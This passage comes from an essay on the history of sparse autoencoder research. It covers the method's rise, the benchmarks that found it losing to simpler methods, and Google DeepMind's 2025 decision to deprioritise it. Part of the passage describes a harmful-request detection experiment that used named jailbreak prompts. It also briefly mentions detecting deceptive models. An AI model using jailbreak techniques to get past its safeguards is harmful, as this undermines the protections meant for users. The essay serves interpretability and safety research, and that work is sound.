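The evidence suggests that the method spread more because of prestige and convenience than because of practical results. Bloom's code, SAE-Vis and Neuronpedia's change of direction all came after Anthropic's paper of October 2023, and their developers borrowed heavily from it, reproducing its displays and following its advice on training. On LessWrong, the post about Anthropic's paper had 287 points by spring 2024, while Conjecture's report from December 2022 had 149. Anthropic's paper was more detailed, which could explain some of that gap. Cunningham's paper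 had appeared only a few weeks before Anthropic's, too short a time to tell whether it would have attracted as many people by itself.

Potts suggests how prestige could have mattered without anyone consciously deferring to it. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic had argued that a young field still working out its goals should be free to explore without fixed benchmarks. Potts sympathises, but thinks that without benchmarks an unknown group has no quick way to show that its idea is better, so famous groups get attention whatever they do. Potts also concedes that benchmarks may encourage people to make small improvements to old ideas. Because researchers agreed so little on how to score an SAE, Anthropic's vivid examples were likely to get more attention than a careful table of results from a less famous team.

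Results were part of the reason the method spread. SAEs reliably produced latents that people could understand, and anyone could check this on Neuronpedia in a few minutes. But newcomers had no evidence that this made SAEs better than other methods for a particular job. It was still reasonable for one student to try the method for three months, since this took few resources and might prove useful, but less reasonable for so many people to do so before anyone had run the easy comparisons.

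The same tools and training programmes soon helped people test SAEs. As a MATS fellow, Joshua Engels worked on the critical study with Kantamneni, and Nanda was a co-author. David Chanin, who helped write SAELens, later found serious faults in the benchmarks for SAEs. Neuronpedia's developers had promised to help find out whether SAEs were any good, and by the end of 2024 anyone could download hundreds of SAEs to test.

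## 2024–2026: the method is compared with simpler ones

An obvious way to judge SAEs is to compare them with older methods on tasks both can do, such as detecting a concept in text or making a model talk about baseball. Researchers ran only a few such comparisons in 2024. Several more appeared in the first two months of 2025, and SAEs lost most of them, although their supporters have found real weaknesses in some of the tests.

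### Warnings in 2024

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper of MIT listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might achieve and gave each a probability. Anthropic published the paper, on Claude 3 Sonnet, sixteen days later, and Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024) compared it with the list the same day. By Casper's count, Anthropic had done the first three, including a proof of concept for a useful kind of task. It had not done the other seven, which included finding and removing a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could.

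Casper thought SAE research was worthwhile but complained that Anthropic kept publishing striking examples without testing whether SAEs beat other ways of editing a model, and that its publicity encouraged people to think interpretability was nearly solved. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had already suggested this to the UK Parliament. Readers replied that Anthropic's team had been clear about how much remained to be done, so the firm was responsible for its own claim. One also pointed out that outsiders could run the missing comparisons on other models, but only a large laboratory could find out whether SAEs worked at this scale. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's priorities in May 2024, but it left the comparisons to others.

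Aleksandar Makelov, George Lange and Neel Nanda tried one that month. They used a well-understood task in GPT-2 small, completing sentences like the one about Alice, Bob and the snack. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* used labels to build a dictionary of features known to matter for the task, and treated its performance as the standard for SAEs. A follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, reported a favourable result. But the SAEs' reconstructions were poor. They reduced the model's performance by 10% when the SAEs had been trained on text from the task, and by 40% when they had been trained on general text, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

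Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned that the usual scores hid this kind of damage. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with an SAE inserted and to 12 when zeros replace the activation. The "loss recovered" is (12 − 3)/(12 − 2), or 90%. Yet the model's uncertainty has grown from the equivalent of about 7 equally likely tokens to about 20. Like OpenAI's researchers, Bushnaq preferred to measure the damage by the share of the original training compute that would produce a model with the same loss. OpenAI's 10% for GPT-4 was the best published result, and Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs would score between 1% and 10%, or worse. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several SAEs, which increases the damage.

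Other researchers broadly agreed about the measure, though some thought an SAE could be useful despite a large loss. Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark removed 30–55% of the performance loss by slightly retraining the language model to work with an unchanged SAE, according to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics. However, researchers who do this are studying a slightly different model.

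*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, October 2024) compared how well SAEs and an established method could make small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone make a weapon, without losing other knowledge. The researchers started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only those a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for one of the models.

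The researchers looked for latents that were often active on text about hazardous biology and rarely active on Wikipedia text. Whenever one activated, they replaced its value with a negative number. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, setting a latent to about −20 moved the model from over 99% confidence in the right answer to over 99% confidence in a wrong one.

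The baseline, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, retrains a few of the model's layers to disrupt its activations on dangerous text and preserve them on ordinary text. For a similar amount of forgetting, the SAE method did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects, but seemed to do less damage to its prediction of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way they are used would have to change a lot. In March 2025, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* argued that a conditional version of the intervention works. In November 2026, *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* took up a question that Farrell's team had left open.

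The best early result for SAEs came from a company that wanted a language model to write software tests without regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text. The company had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. Adam Karvonen and others instead suppressed the relevant SAE latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that this worked better than the baselines when labelled examples were scarce. The result is more impressive because the problem was real and not invented to suit SAEs, but it was only one problem, and the company did not put the solution into production. There may also have been an easier fix, since an ordinary program can detect regular expressions in a model's output.

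### AxBench: 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) was the first broad comparison. It tested about a dozen methods on two Gemma 2 models. Christopher Potts, a co-author, had called the rush to SAEs premature five months earlier.

AxBench used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so the SAEs supposedly had a latent for each one. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them written by a language model to express the concept. In the detection test, each method had to pick out new passages containing the concept. Some of the other passages used a related word in a different sense. For example, if the concept were banking, a passage might mention a river bank.

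In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring the concept into the answer. A language model judged the concept, the relevance of the answer and its fluency, giving each 0, 1 or 2. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The score is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent, relevant answer gets 0 if it never mentions the concept and 1.5 if it mentions it weakly. Each steering method was tested at 14 strengths on half of the instructions, and the best strength was then scored on the other half.

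The table gives average results. For detection, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The highest possible steering score is 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
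| SAE latent chosen by its Neuronpedia description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAE's poor detection score seems to have been mostly due to the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledged that Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions often covered particular words rather than broader ideas. Still, the better-chosen latents scored lower than a simple difference of averages and about the same as counting words. They were also no better at steering.

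The steering results count less clearly against SAEs. SAEs did badly, but better than linear probes, and prompting is very hard to beat because companies train these models to follow prompts. Wu and colleagues had also developed ReFT-r1, so they had a reason to welcome a result that favored it over SAEs. They published their code and data, so others could check the results.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched latents with the topic tags that users gave posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, and chose a steering strength for each latent separately. On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

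This is good evidence that well-chosen latents can steer much better than AxBench suggested, but weaker evidence that SAEs can match LoRA. AxBench began with a list of concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen used only concepts for which they had already found a promising latent. They also took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of running it on their own concepts. Prompting scored higher on these concepts than it had in AxBench, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to work with than a Neuronpedia description, and LoRA might have scored higher too.

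### Probing with scarce and messy data

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs where they thought SAEs were most likely to outperform linear probes on the original activations, which was on tasks with few or unreliable examples. When clean data is plentiful, the linear probe should do well, because an SAE can only lose information. But a linear probe considers thousands of numbers, so it can easily learn the wrong pattern from scarce or unreliable data. If latents really match concepts, a probe that uses only a handful of relevant ones should be less prone to this error.

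The team collected 113 classification tasks, such as distinguishing front-page headlines from other headlines. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope.

Five other methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, served as baselines. The team imagined a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on held-back data, and uses it on new data. They measured how well this practitioner would do with and without SAE probes. Adding an option can make the result worse, because a bad method may look best on the held-back data by luck. Under normal conditions, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes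 would have slightly lowered average performance.

The team then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.
- For eight tasks, they tested the probes on a different kind of text from the training data, such as a translation.

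SAE probes gave no improvement on average under any of these conditions. On altered text, they often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.64 when the team translated the text into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

Kantamneni and colleagues had wanted SAEs to win, but several times they found a promising result, looked for a stronger baseline, and saw the advantage shrink or disappear. For example, Anthropic had reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. Anthropic used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni's team had used only the values at the last token. When the team did the same as Anthropic, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.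 But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Once the team trained ordinary probes that could learn how much weight to give each token, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

The result was similar when the team used latents to look for mistakes in datasets. Where one latent's output conflicted with the official labels in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the latent was often correct. Another latent led them to notice that, in a test for AI-written text, the AI's passages tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Ordinary probes also revealed both problems. But the team found SAEs easier to use, partly because Neuronpedia already had the necessary tools, and the grammar latent was much better than an ordinary probe at classifying the mislabelled sentences. This part of the study bears more directly than the rest on the case for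 SAEs as tools of discovery.

One objection is that even a perfect SAE might do worse than the baselines in this comparison. A model may have no single concept of a front-page headline, so a correct dictionary wouldn't contain one. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that true features might help a probe only a little. They also chose the layer where the baselines performed best, which may have favoured the baselines. Unlike an SAE probe with 16 latents, an ordinary probe can combine many weak clues in that layer.

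Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* also objects that most tests have used clean labels and new data much like the training data. This objection applies less well here, because Kantamneni's team deliberately tried bad labels and changed text. Their study is strong evidence against using SAEs in place of ordinary probes when labels are available, but it provides much less evidence about whether the latents are real.

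### Do the latents belong to the model?

Three other groups of researchers studied that question in early 2025. Heap and colleagues ran the test in which SAEs for language models with random weights often scored about as well for interpretability as SAEs for trained models. As a control, they fed a trained model new random numbers for each occurrence of a token, so a repeated word never gave the model the same input twice. The control scored close to chance, so interpretability scores do at least fall when activations have no consistent link to the text.

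The gap between random and trained models was larger for small models, which may explain why Anthropic's test on a one-layer model had been more reassuring. Heap and colleagues argue in defence of SAEs that if a random network passes on sparse patterns already in the text, an SAE that finds them is describing the network correctly. They also note that SAEs had found far more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. The result therefore casts more doubt on the scores than on SAEs, but before 2025 researchers had relied heavily on those scores as evidence that SAEs worked.

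Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point, to see whether the SAEs would learn the same latents. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, only 30% of the latents were shared. If an SAE simply recovered the model's features, one would expect much more overlap.

But two incomplete lists of features can differ without either being wrong. If the model had about 437,000 features, all equally easy to find, and each SAE found a random 131,000 of them, the two dictionaries would also share 30%. Real features probably aren't equally easy to find, and common ones should turn up in both lists. The result means that researchers shouldn't treat one dictionary as the model's own list of concepts, but it doesn't prove that the other 70% are false.

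Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and their co-authors came to a similar conclusion by comparing SAEs of different sizes. They added latents from a large SAE to a smaller one and found that some contained information the smaller one had missed. They then trained another SAE on the dictionary directions of a large SAE to see whether its latents could be broken down further. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Neither size gave a final set of basic units. Leask's team suggested choosing a size to suit the task, which is sensible for a practical tool but means giving up on finding the one correct dictionary.

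The problem looked worse in 2026, when Korznikov's team tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known and most designs found fewer than a tenth of them. But that rate depends on how the data were made. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test in which one design recovered 100% of the features when its settings matched how often the features occurred, and 3.9% when they didn't. Nobody knows which case is closer to a real language model. Korznikov's team also found that partly random SAEs scored almost as well for interpretability as fully trained ones. This result is harder to rebut because it doesn't depend on assumptions about the true features.

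### Problems with the benchmarks

Some of the disagreement about SAEs could come from bad tests. SAEBench, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, gave researchers a common set of tests. Besides probing and automated interpretability, it measures whether removing latents can undo a bias deliberately trained into a probe, and whether one fact about something can be changed without changing related facts. On most of the practical tests, newer SAE designs were not consistently better than older ones, even though they reconstructed activations more accurately.

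In May 2026 Chanin tested how reliable such scores are. Rerunning the same test on the same SAE with different random seeds changed the most stable score by about 0.2% and another by 23%. Chanin then trained four slightly different versions of one design, three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those were basic measures of reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best in each of the three runs.

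A researcher who ran one of these tests only once could easily have published an improvement that was just noise. This weakens many claims that one SAE design was slightly better than another, but the unfavorable comparisons with simpler methods still stand, because the most reliable test was the one built on Kantamneni's datasets.

The field's own leaders had described other problems by then. The review by Sharkey and colleagues, published on 27 January 2025, had 29 authors, including people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and Goodfire. It lists eight limitations of SAEs and their relatives. Besides large errors and high costs, they include the following:

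- SAEs treat features as separate directions, although their arrangement can carry meaning. A model may place the months of the year in a circle, for example.
- SAEs describe a model's activations, but not the computations that produce them.
- An SAE may lack the concept a user needs. SAEs trained on general text usually had no good latent for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chat conversations did.
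- Sparse codes are not always easier to understand, as the problem of absorption shows.

The review still called this the most popular family of unsupervised methods for breaking a model into parts. It collected its authors' perspectives, and individual authors did not necessarily endorse every criticism. Even so, people who were building SAEs had co-authored a long list of reasons to doubt them two months before DeepMind's announcement.

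### Why the results disagree

Lamsiyah and colleagues argue in their October 2026 survey that studies often reach different conclusions because they address different questions. For example, one project removes information about language from text representations so that a search in English can find a relevant page in French. Another tries to strengthen that information to make a model answer in a chosen language, so it can use a latent for French that the first project would want to remove.

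The choice of baseline also matters. Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones on safety-related data, but their ordinary classifiers used only one token. Kantamneni's team had found that a better baseline could change such a result a lot. Lamsiyah and colleagues do not treat the difference in baselines as the full explanation, because the two studies also used different data and classifiers.

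On CLaS-Bench, a test of controlling a model's output language, steering with a difference of averages scored 84.5 when researchers computed the difference from the model's original activations and 42.3 when they computed it from SAE latents. The original activations clearly worked better, but the two methods used different layers of the model, so the SAE may not have caused the whole gap.

The survey also separates claims that researchers sometimes confuse. A latent can be easy to describe without being useful, and it can be useful for steering even if the model never uses it that way on its own. AxBench and the probing study tested usefulness, while Heap's and Korznikov's teams tested whether a good description proves that the SAE has found something the model learned. SAEs did poorly on both kinds of test, but success on one would not have made up for failure on the other.

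### Why strong baselines came late

The date of the first strong comparison depends on what counts as strong. Makelov, Lange and Nanda compared SAEs with supervised features in May 2024, but only on one kind of sentence. That October, Farrell's team compared SAEs with an established method on a practical problem. AxBench was the first to compare them with several strong methods across hundreds of concepts. It came almost 16 months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* and just over two years after Conjecture's first report.

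Part of the delay was practical. Farrell's, Wu's and Kantamneni's teams all used Gemma Scope, which became available only at the end of July 2024. Before then, a researcher who got a bad result might have blamed a badly trained SAE or a model too simple to have interesting concepts. AxBench appeared six months after Gemma Scope, which is not especially slow.

But researchers could have run a smaller comparison much earlier, using the SAEs for GPT-2 small that Bloom released in February 2024. Labelled examples were cheap. At Wu and colleagues' price per example, the training data for all 500 concepts cost less than $5.

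Researchers may have thought SAEs needed to improve before being compared with simpler methods. Kantamneni's team compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. All eight had been trained for the same later benchmark, so even the older designs may have been better than the SAEs available in 2023. Still, the result suggests that an earlier comparison would have produced much the same result.

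Another reason was the way people measured progress. In April 2024, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues wrote in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning* that Anthropic had no gold-standard measure of quality and found the training loss a useful substitute. *SAGE* (2024) called the lack of known features a central obstacle to realistic evaluation. This lack made it hard to show that latents were correct, but researchers could still test whether latents helped with a labelled task by checking the results against the labels. I suspect the search for a way to recognise true features distracted people from this easier question.

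Researchers who mainly wanted to find unknown concepts may have thought probing irrelevant, but the field had hardly any tests that could have shown SAEs failing to find such concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task. One was Farrell's, and the other, from September 2024, was by Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger, who found that SAE latents were worse than neurons at separating different facts about places.

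### How independent the critics were

Seven critical studies appeared before DeepMind announced its change of priorities, but several shared authors or advisers.

| Study | Date | Affiliations | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and Geiger | September 2024 | Geiger: Pr(AI)²R Group | Geiger also co-wrote AxBench |
| Farrell and colleagues | October 2024 | MATS; Conmy: Google DeepMind | Conmy helped develop Gated SAEs and Gemma Scope |
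| Wu and colleagues | January 2025 | Stanford; Pr(AI)²R Group | Introduced a rival method; thanked Nanda for advice |
| Heap and colleagues | January 2025 | University of Bristol | No authors in common with the other six |
| Paulo and Belrose | January 2025 | EleutherAI | EleutherAI publishes an SAE library |
| Leask and co-authors | February 2025 | Durham University and others | Nanda, Bloom and Sharkey were co-authors |
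| Kantamneni and colleagues | February 2025 | MIT; MATS | Nanda was senior author; Rajamanoharan helped develop Gated SAEs |

The seven studies appear to come from four groups. Three have close links to Nanda's team at DeepMind, and two come from Geiger and his collaborators. The groups in Bristol and at EleutherAI seem to have been separate from both. The three comparisons on practical tasks also relied on Gemma Scope, so a flaw in that collection of autoencoders could have affected all of them. Kantamneni's replication with Llama Scope makes it less likely that such a flaw explains the probing results.

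Wu's team had a competing method to promote, while Nanda, Conmy and Rajamanoharan had spent much of the previous year building SAEs and had good reasons to hope they would work. Both groups reported that SAEs lose to simpler methods, so neither group's bias can explain the result. DeepMind's team was running its own probing experiment at about the same time, and its decision in March 2025 was partly a response to evidence that its members had helped to produce.

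## March 2025: Google DeepMind gives the method lower priority

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAEs its main focus in April 2024, but announced in March 2025 that it was giving SAE research lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision on 26 March in an informal post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Neel Nanda and several others who had built Gemma Scope were among the eight authors.

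The DeepMind team started from the old problem that nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against. Anyone who typed a sentence into Neuronpedia could see that many of the active latents had no clear explanation, but this didn't settle whether SAEs were good enough to be useful. The team reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some easier job possible. It therefore looked for a downstream task, meaning one that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. The task had to have an objective score, matter to other people and give SAEs a reasonable chance of outperforming other methods.

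### Harmful requests in disguise

The team chose to detect whether a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful. It made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, text that tricks a model into complying with requests it would normally refuse. The team labeled harmful requests as harmful even if the jailbreak worked. It also turned some harmful requests into innocent ones, for example by asking the model how many words the request contained. A detector that relied only on alarming words would wrongly flag these.

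A detector can also do well by learning the quirks of its training data. To check for this, the team added a test set from different sources, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that did not appear in training.

| | Training and validation | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that look toxic and that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset |
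| Jailbreaks | Three role-playing prompts and a string of characters from an automated attack | Two other prompts, "evil confidant" and "Pliny" |
| Harmless rewordings | Count the words; ignore this item in a list | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The team read the activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe on these activations has 3,584 weights, almost as many as there were training examples. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, the team thought a sparse probe, limited to a few SAE latents, would be less likely to pick up misleading patterns.

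If the latents represented real concepts such as violence or danger, the sparse probe should rely on those concepts and still work when the jailbreaks changed. The team predicted that the linear probe would do at least as well as the sparse probe on familiar data, but that the sparse probe might do better on the shifted data.

### The linear probe wins

The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted data.

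Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on the validation data, but their performance dropped more than the linear probe's on the shifted data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The post is inconsistent about the size of this drop. In the summary, the result is described as distinctly worse, but in the detailed results it is described as a small gap that remains with five or more latents.

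The team wondered whether it had used the wrong SAEs. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on general text formatted as user messages, without the model's replies, so they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in conversations. The team trained new SAEs on real conversations and separately fine-tuned the existing ones, training them further on the same data. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap. Resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning made no clear difference, nor did adding the probe's own prompts to the training data. These checks make it less likely that one easily fixed fault explains the result, although the team thought its data might be too noisy to show small improvements.

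In another test, the team trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, instead of the original activation. The probe scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar data, but on the shifted data it scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned ones. If these are differences in AUROC, like the team's main result, the probe on reconstructions misranked about 1 in 20 pairs of positive and negative examples in the shifted data, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations.

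This result is stronger evidence against SAEs than the failure of the sparse probes. The probe on x̂ could use every latent at once, so a limit on the number of latents can't explain its worse performance. The SAE must have removed or distorted information that matters for recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the lost performance.

### A question mark gives the data away

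SAEs did help the team prepare the experiment. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. The sets also differed in smaller ways, such as how often a prompt ended in a bracket. A detector could have scored well from punctuation alone, so the team made the formatting uniform.

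Cleaning the data also helped the linear probe. On the original data, it would probably have learned to treat a question mark as a sign that a prompt was harmless, and misclassified harmful questions. The linear probe's score of 0.999 is therefore partly due to the SAE, and the team acknowledged that the cleaning "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs". The team could have measured this effect by running both methods on the uncleaned data as well and letting a person discard suspicious latents.

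The advantage would matter less if people could find such flaws without an SAE. Smith and colleagues doubted they would have noticed the question marks with only linear probes, unless they had read through the data by hand. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws by reading the text that most strongly activated a linear probe.

Checking data is still a practical use for SAEs, and it takes fairly little compute. Because the flaw is in the data, a researcher can look for it with freely available SAEs for a small model before training anything on a larger model that has no SAEs.

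### Should a perfect SAE have won?

After seeing the results, the team was no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. It distinguished three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn: random noise in the training set, misleading patterns that hold only in data of the same kind, and the real signal. Both methods were almost perfect on the validation data, so noise was not the problem. The sparse probes must have relied more on misleading patterns or captured less of the real signal. The team suggested four possible reasons:

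- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to express it.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary.
- The dictionary may represent misleading patterns just as well as the real signal.

The last possibility undermines the original prediction most directly. A question mark is a valid concept, so an ideal SAE should have a latent for it. Limiting a probe to a few latents restricts it to a few concepts but doesn't ensure that they are the right ones.

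Sam Marks of Anthropic made a similar objection on X and copied the exchange to LessWrong. Marks thought sparse probes might generalise no better than ordinary ones even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people could understand. In Marks's view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. Marks thought a fair test would let a person read the latents and decide which ones the probe should use. In the early version of the experiment, for example, the person could have excluded the question-mark latent.

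Marks and others had already tried this in 2024. They used SAE latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's professions from their biographies, without data that separated gender from profession. But Marks acknowledged a later finding that deleting gendered words also does well on that task, so the success was less impressive than it had seemed.

A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the model's own concept of harmful intent, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent, may differ slightly from the one in the human labels. An accurate SAE would find the model's concept, while a probe trained on the labels would learn the human one and score higher. The commenter suggested predicting something the model itself does, such as whether it will refuse a request.

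Predicting refusals would be a fairer test of whether latents describe the model, but it wouldn't help a company that needs to catch harmful requests. Nanda replied to Marks that if SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, they should help with tasks people care about. He would have accepted a score slightly below the linear probe's, but he thought a large gap meant that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, whether or not the model had a concept of harmful intent.

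The linear probe was also already almost perfect, which left SAEs little room to improve on it. The experiment showed that an SAE isn't needed for this task, but it didn't test whether one might help with a harder task at which linear probes fail. The team said it couldn't confidently generalise to every case in which new data differs from the training data.

### From one result to a change of plan

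Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening but said those results alone would not have made them change direction. They pointed to parallel studies, some by members of the same team, in which SAEs had done worse than other methods at probing, unlearning and steering. Apollo Research had recently found that linear probes also beat SAEs at detecting deception. SAEs had known faults too, such as absorption and latents that miss examples of the concept they are supposed to detect. The few clear successes against baselines, such as suppressing regular expressions, mostly involved narrow tasks or simple concepts. The team argued that no single failure meant much, but that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should have been easier to find tasks where they beat other methods.

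That argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on which tasks people had tried. Probing, unlearning and steering towards a named concept all suit methods that learn from labelled examples. Nanda said that people had originally hoped SAEs would find things nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and break an activation down completely. He still thought the first was promising and said the team had tested the other two.

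The negative results are strong evidence against the more ambitious hopes for SAEs, but much weaker evidence against using them for discovery. Tom McGrath of Goodfire emphasised discovery in his reply, arguing that learning without labels is the only way to learn something new. He cared more about discovery than about SAEs in particular.

The team gave lower priority only to research on understanding and improving SAEs, at least in the short term. It would keep using SAEs as a tool, and thought they were especially promising for investigating puzzling behaviour in models. It would consider returning to SAE research if somebody made progress on the main faults or if it found an important problem that it could realistically solve. Meanwhile, it planned to study how models differ from one another, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. It also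 doubted that relatives of the SAE, such as transcoders, would transform the field soon.

The team recommended that researchers who stayed with SAEs compete less over reconstruction error at a given sparsity and work more on what limits SAEs in practice. It also asked whether people could train acceptable SAEs with much less compute.

The claim about over-investment was more speculative, and the team presented it that way. The team argued that the field's large investment had made most sense when SAEs seemed likely to transform the rest of interpretability. If a project would be ten times as valuable as a safe alternative if it succeeded, and its estimated chance of success falls from 20% to 5%, its expected value falls from twice that of the alternative to half. Some researchers should then move to other work, even if the original choice was sensible.

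But Smith and colleagues did not estimate this chance, or say how many people worked on SAEs or how many should. Their evidence supports putting less effort into SAEs than a field of optimists would, but doesn't show how much less.

Marks thought some of the evidence should lower people's confidence in interpretability as a whole, because if an ordinary classifier can detect harmful requests, nobody has to understand the model to detect them. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, agreed with most of this and had become more doubtful about interpretability in general. He still thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort people had put into them.

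Marks had always treated SAEs as a sophisticated way to group similar activations, and had hoped only for vague but useful insights. Others had hoped for a complete and accurate account of what is inside a model, which they could search for signs of danger. Marks agreed that these people probably had to change their minds a lot. The same results could therefore justify different decisions, depending on what each researcher had expected SAEs to do.

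DeepMind's decision looks much more like learning than copying. The team had spent a year building SAEs, tested them on a task where it thought they might do well, and published a result that reflected badly on its own work. According to Nanda, team members also disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

The post's format made it easier for readers to copy the decision without understanding it. Nanda admitted that it was awkward to present an overall change of mind together with an experiment that was only one of the reasons for it. A hurried reader could conclude that DeepMind had refuted SAEs with a single test, and might give them up because the test came from DeepMind.

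### The December 2025 statement

Nanda's doubts also extended beyond SAEs. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, he said he no longer hoped that mechanistic interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the Google DeepMind team's new approach. Joshua Engels, who had worked on the critical probing study, co-wrote it.

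The team recommended starting with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choosing a "proxy task", something measurable today that would show progress on it. It advised researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering and linear probes, and to invent new ones only when those fail. The team gave several reasons for the change besides its disappointment with SAEs. One was that newer models behaved in more interesting ways, so researchers could study problems that had previously been hypothetical.

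In the statement, the team was more critical of its 2024 work than it had been in the March post. It said it had made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster if it had judged SAEs by practical tasks instead of reconstruction and sparsity. It had started working on SAEs because they might make any activation readable. Six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it felt it had learned little about whether they could. Its new designs reduced reconstruction error, but it didn't know how a lower error affected an SAE's usefulness, or how low the error had to be.

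This is strong evidence about how the field judged progress, because it comes from the people who developed the Gated and JumpReLU designs. It supports the complaint that researchers spent too long improving a measure from which they could not tell whether to continue. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* had similarly warned that reconstruction error might be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. However, the DeepMind researchers were judging in hindsight and recommending the alternative, so they may overestimate how much they would have learned from earlier tests.

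Some useful tests were possible earlier. A commenter on the March post recalled that researchers at MATS had compared several simple methods in 2023. They found that linear probes were very good for classification and that differences of averages worked well for both classification and steering. They didn't include SAEs, which were only just appearing, and they published their results as one figure in a longer paper.

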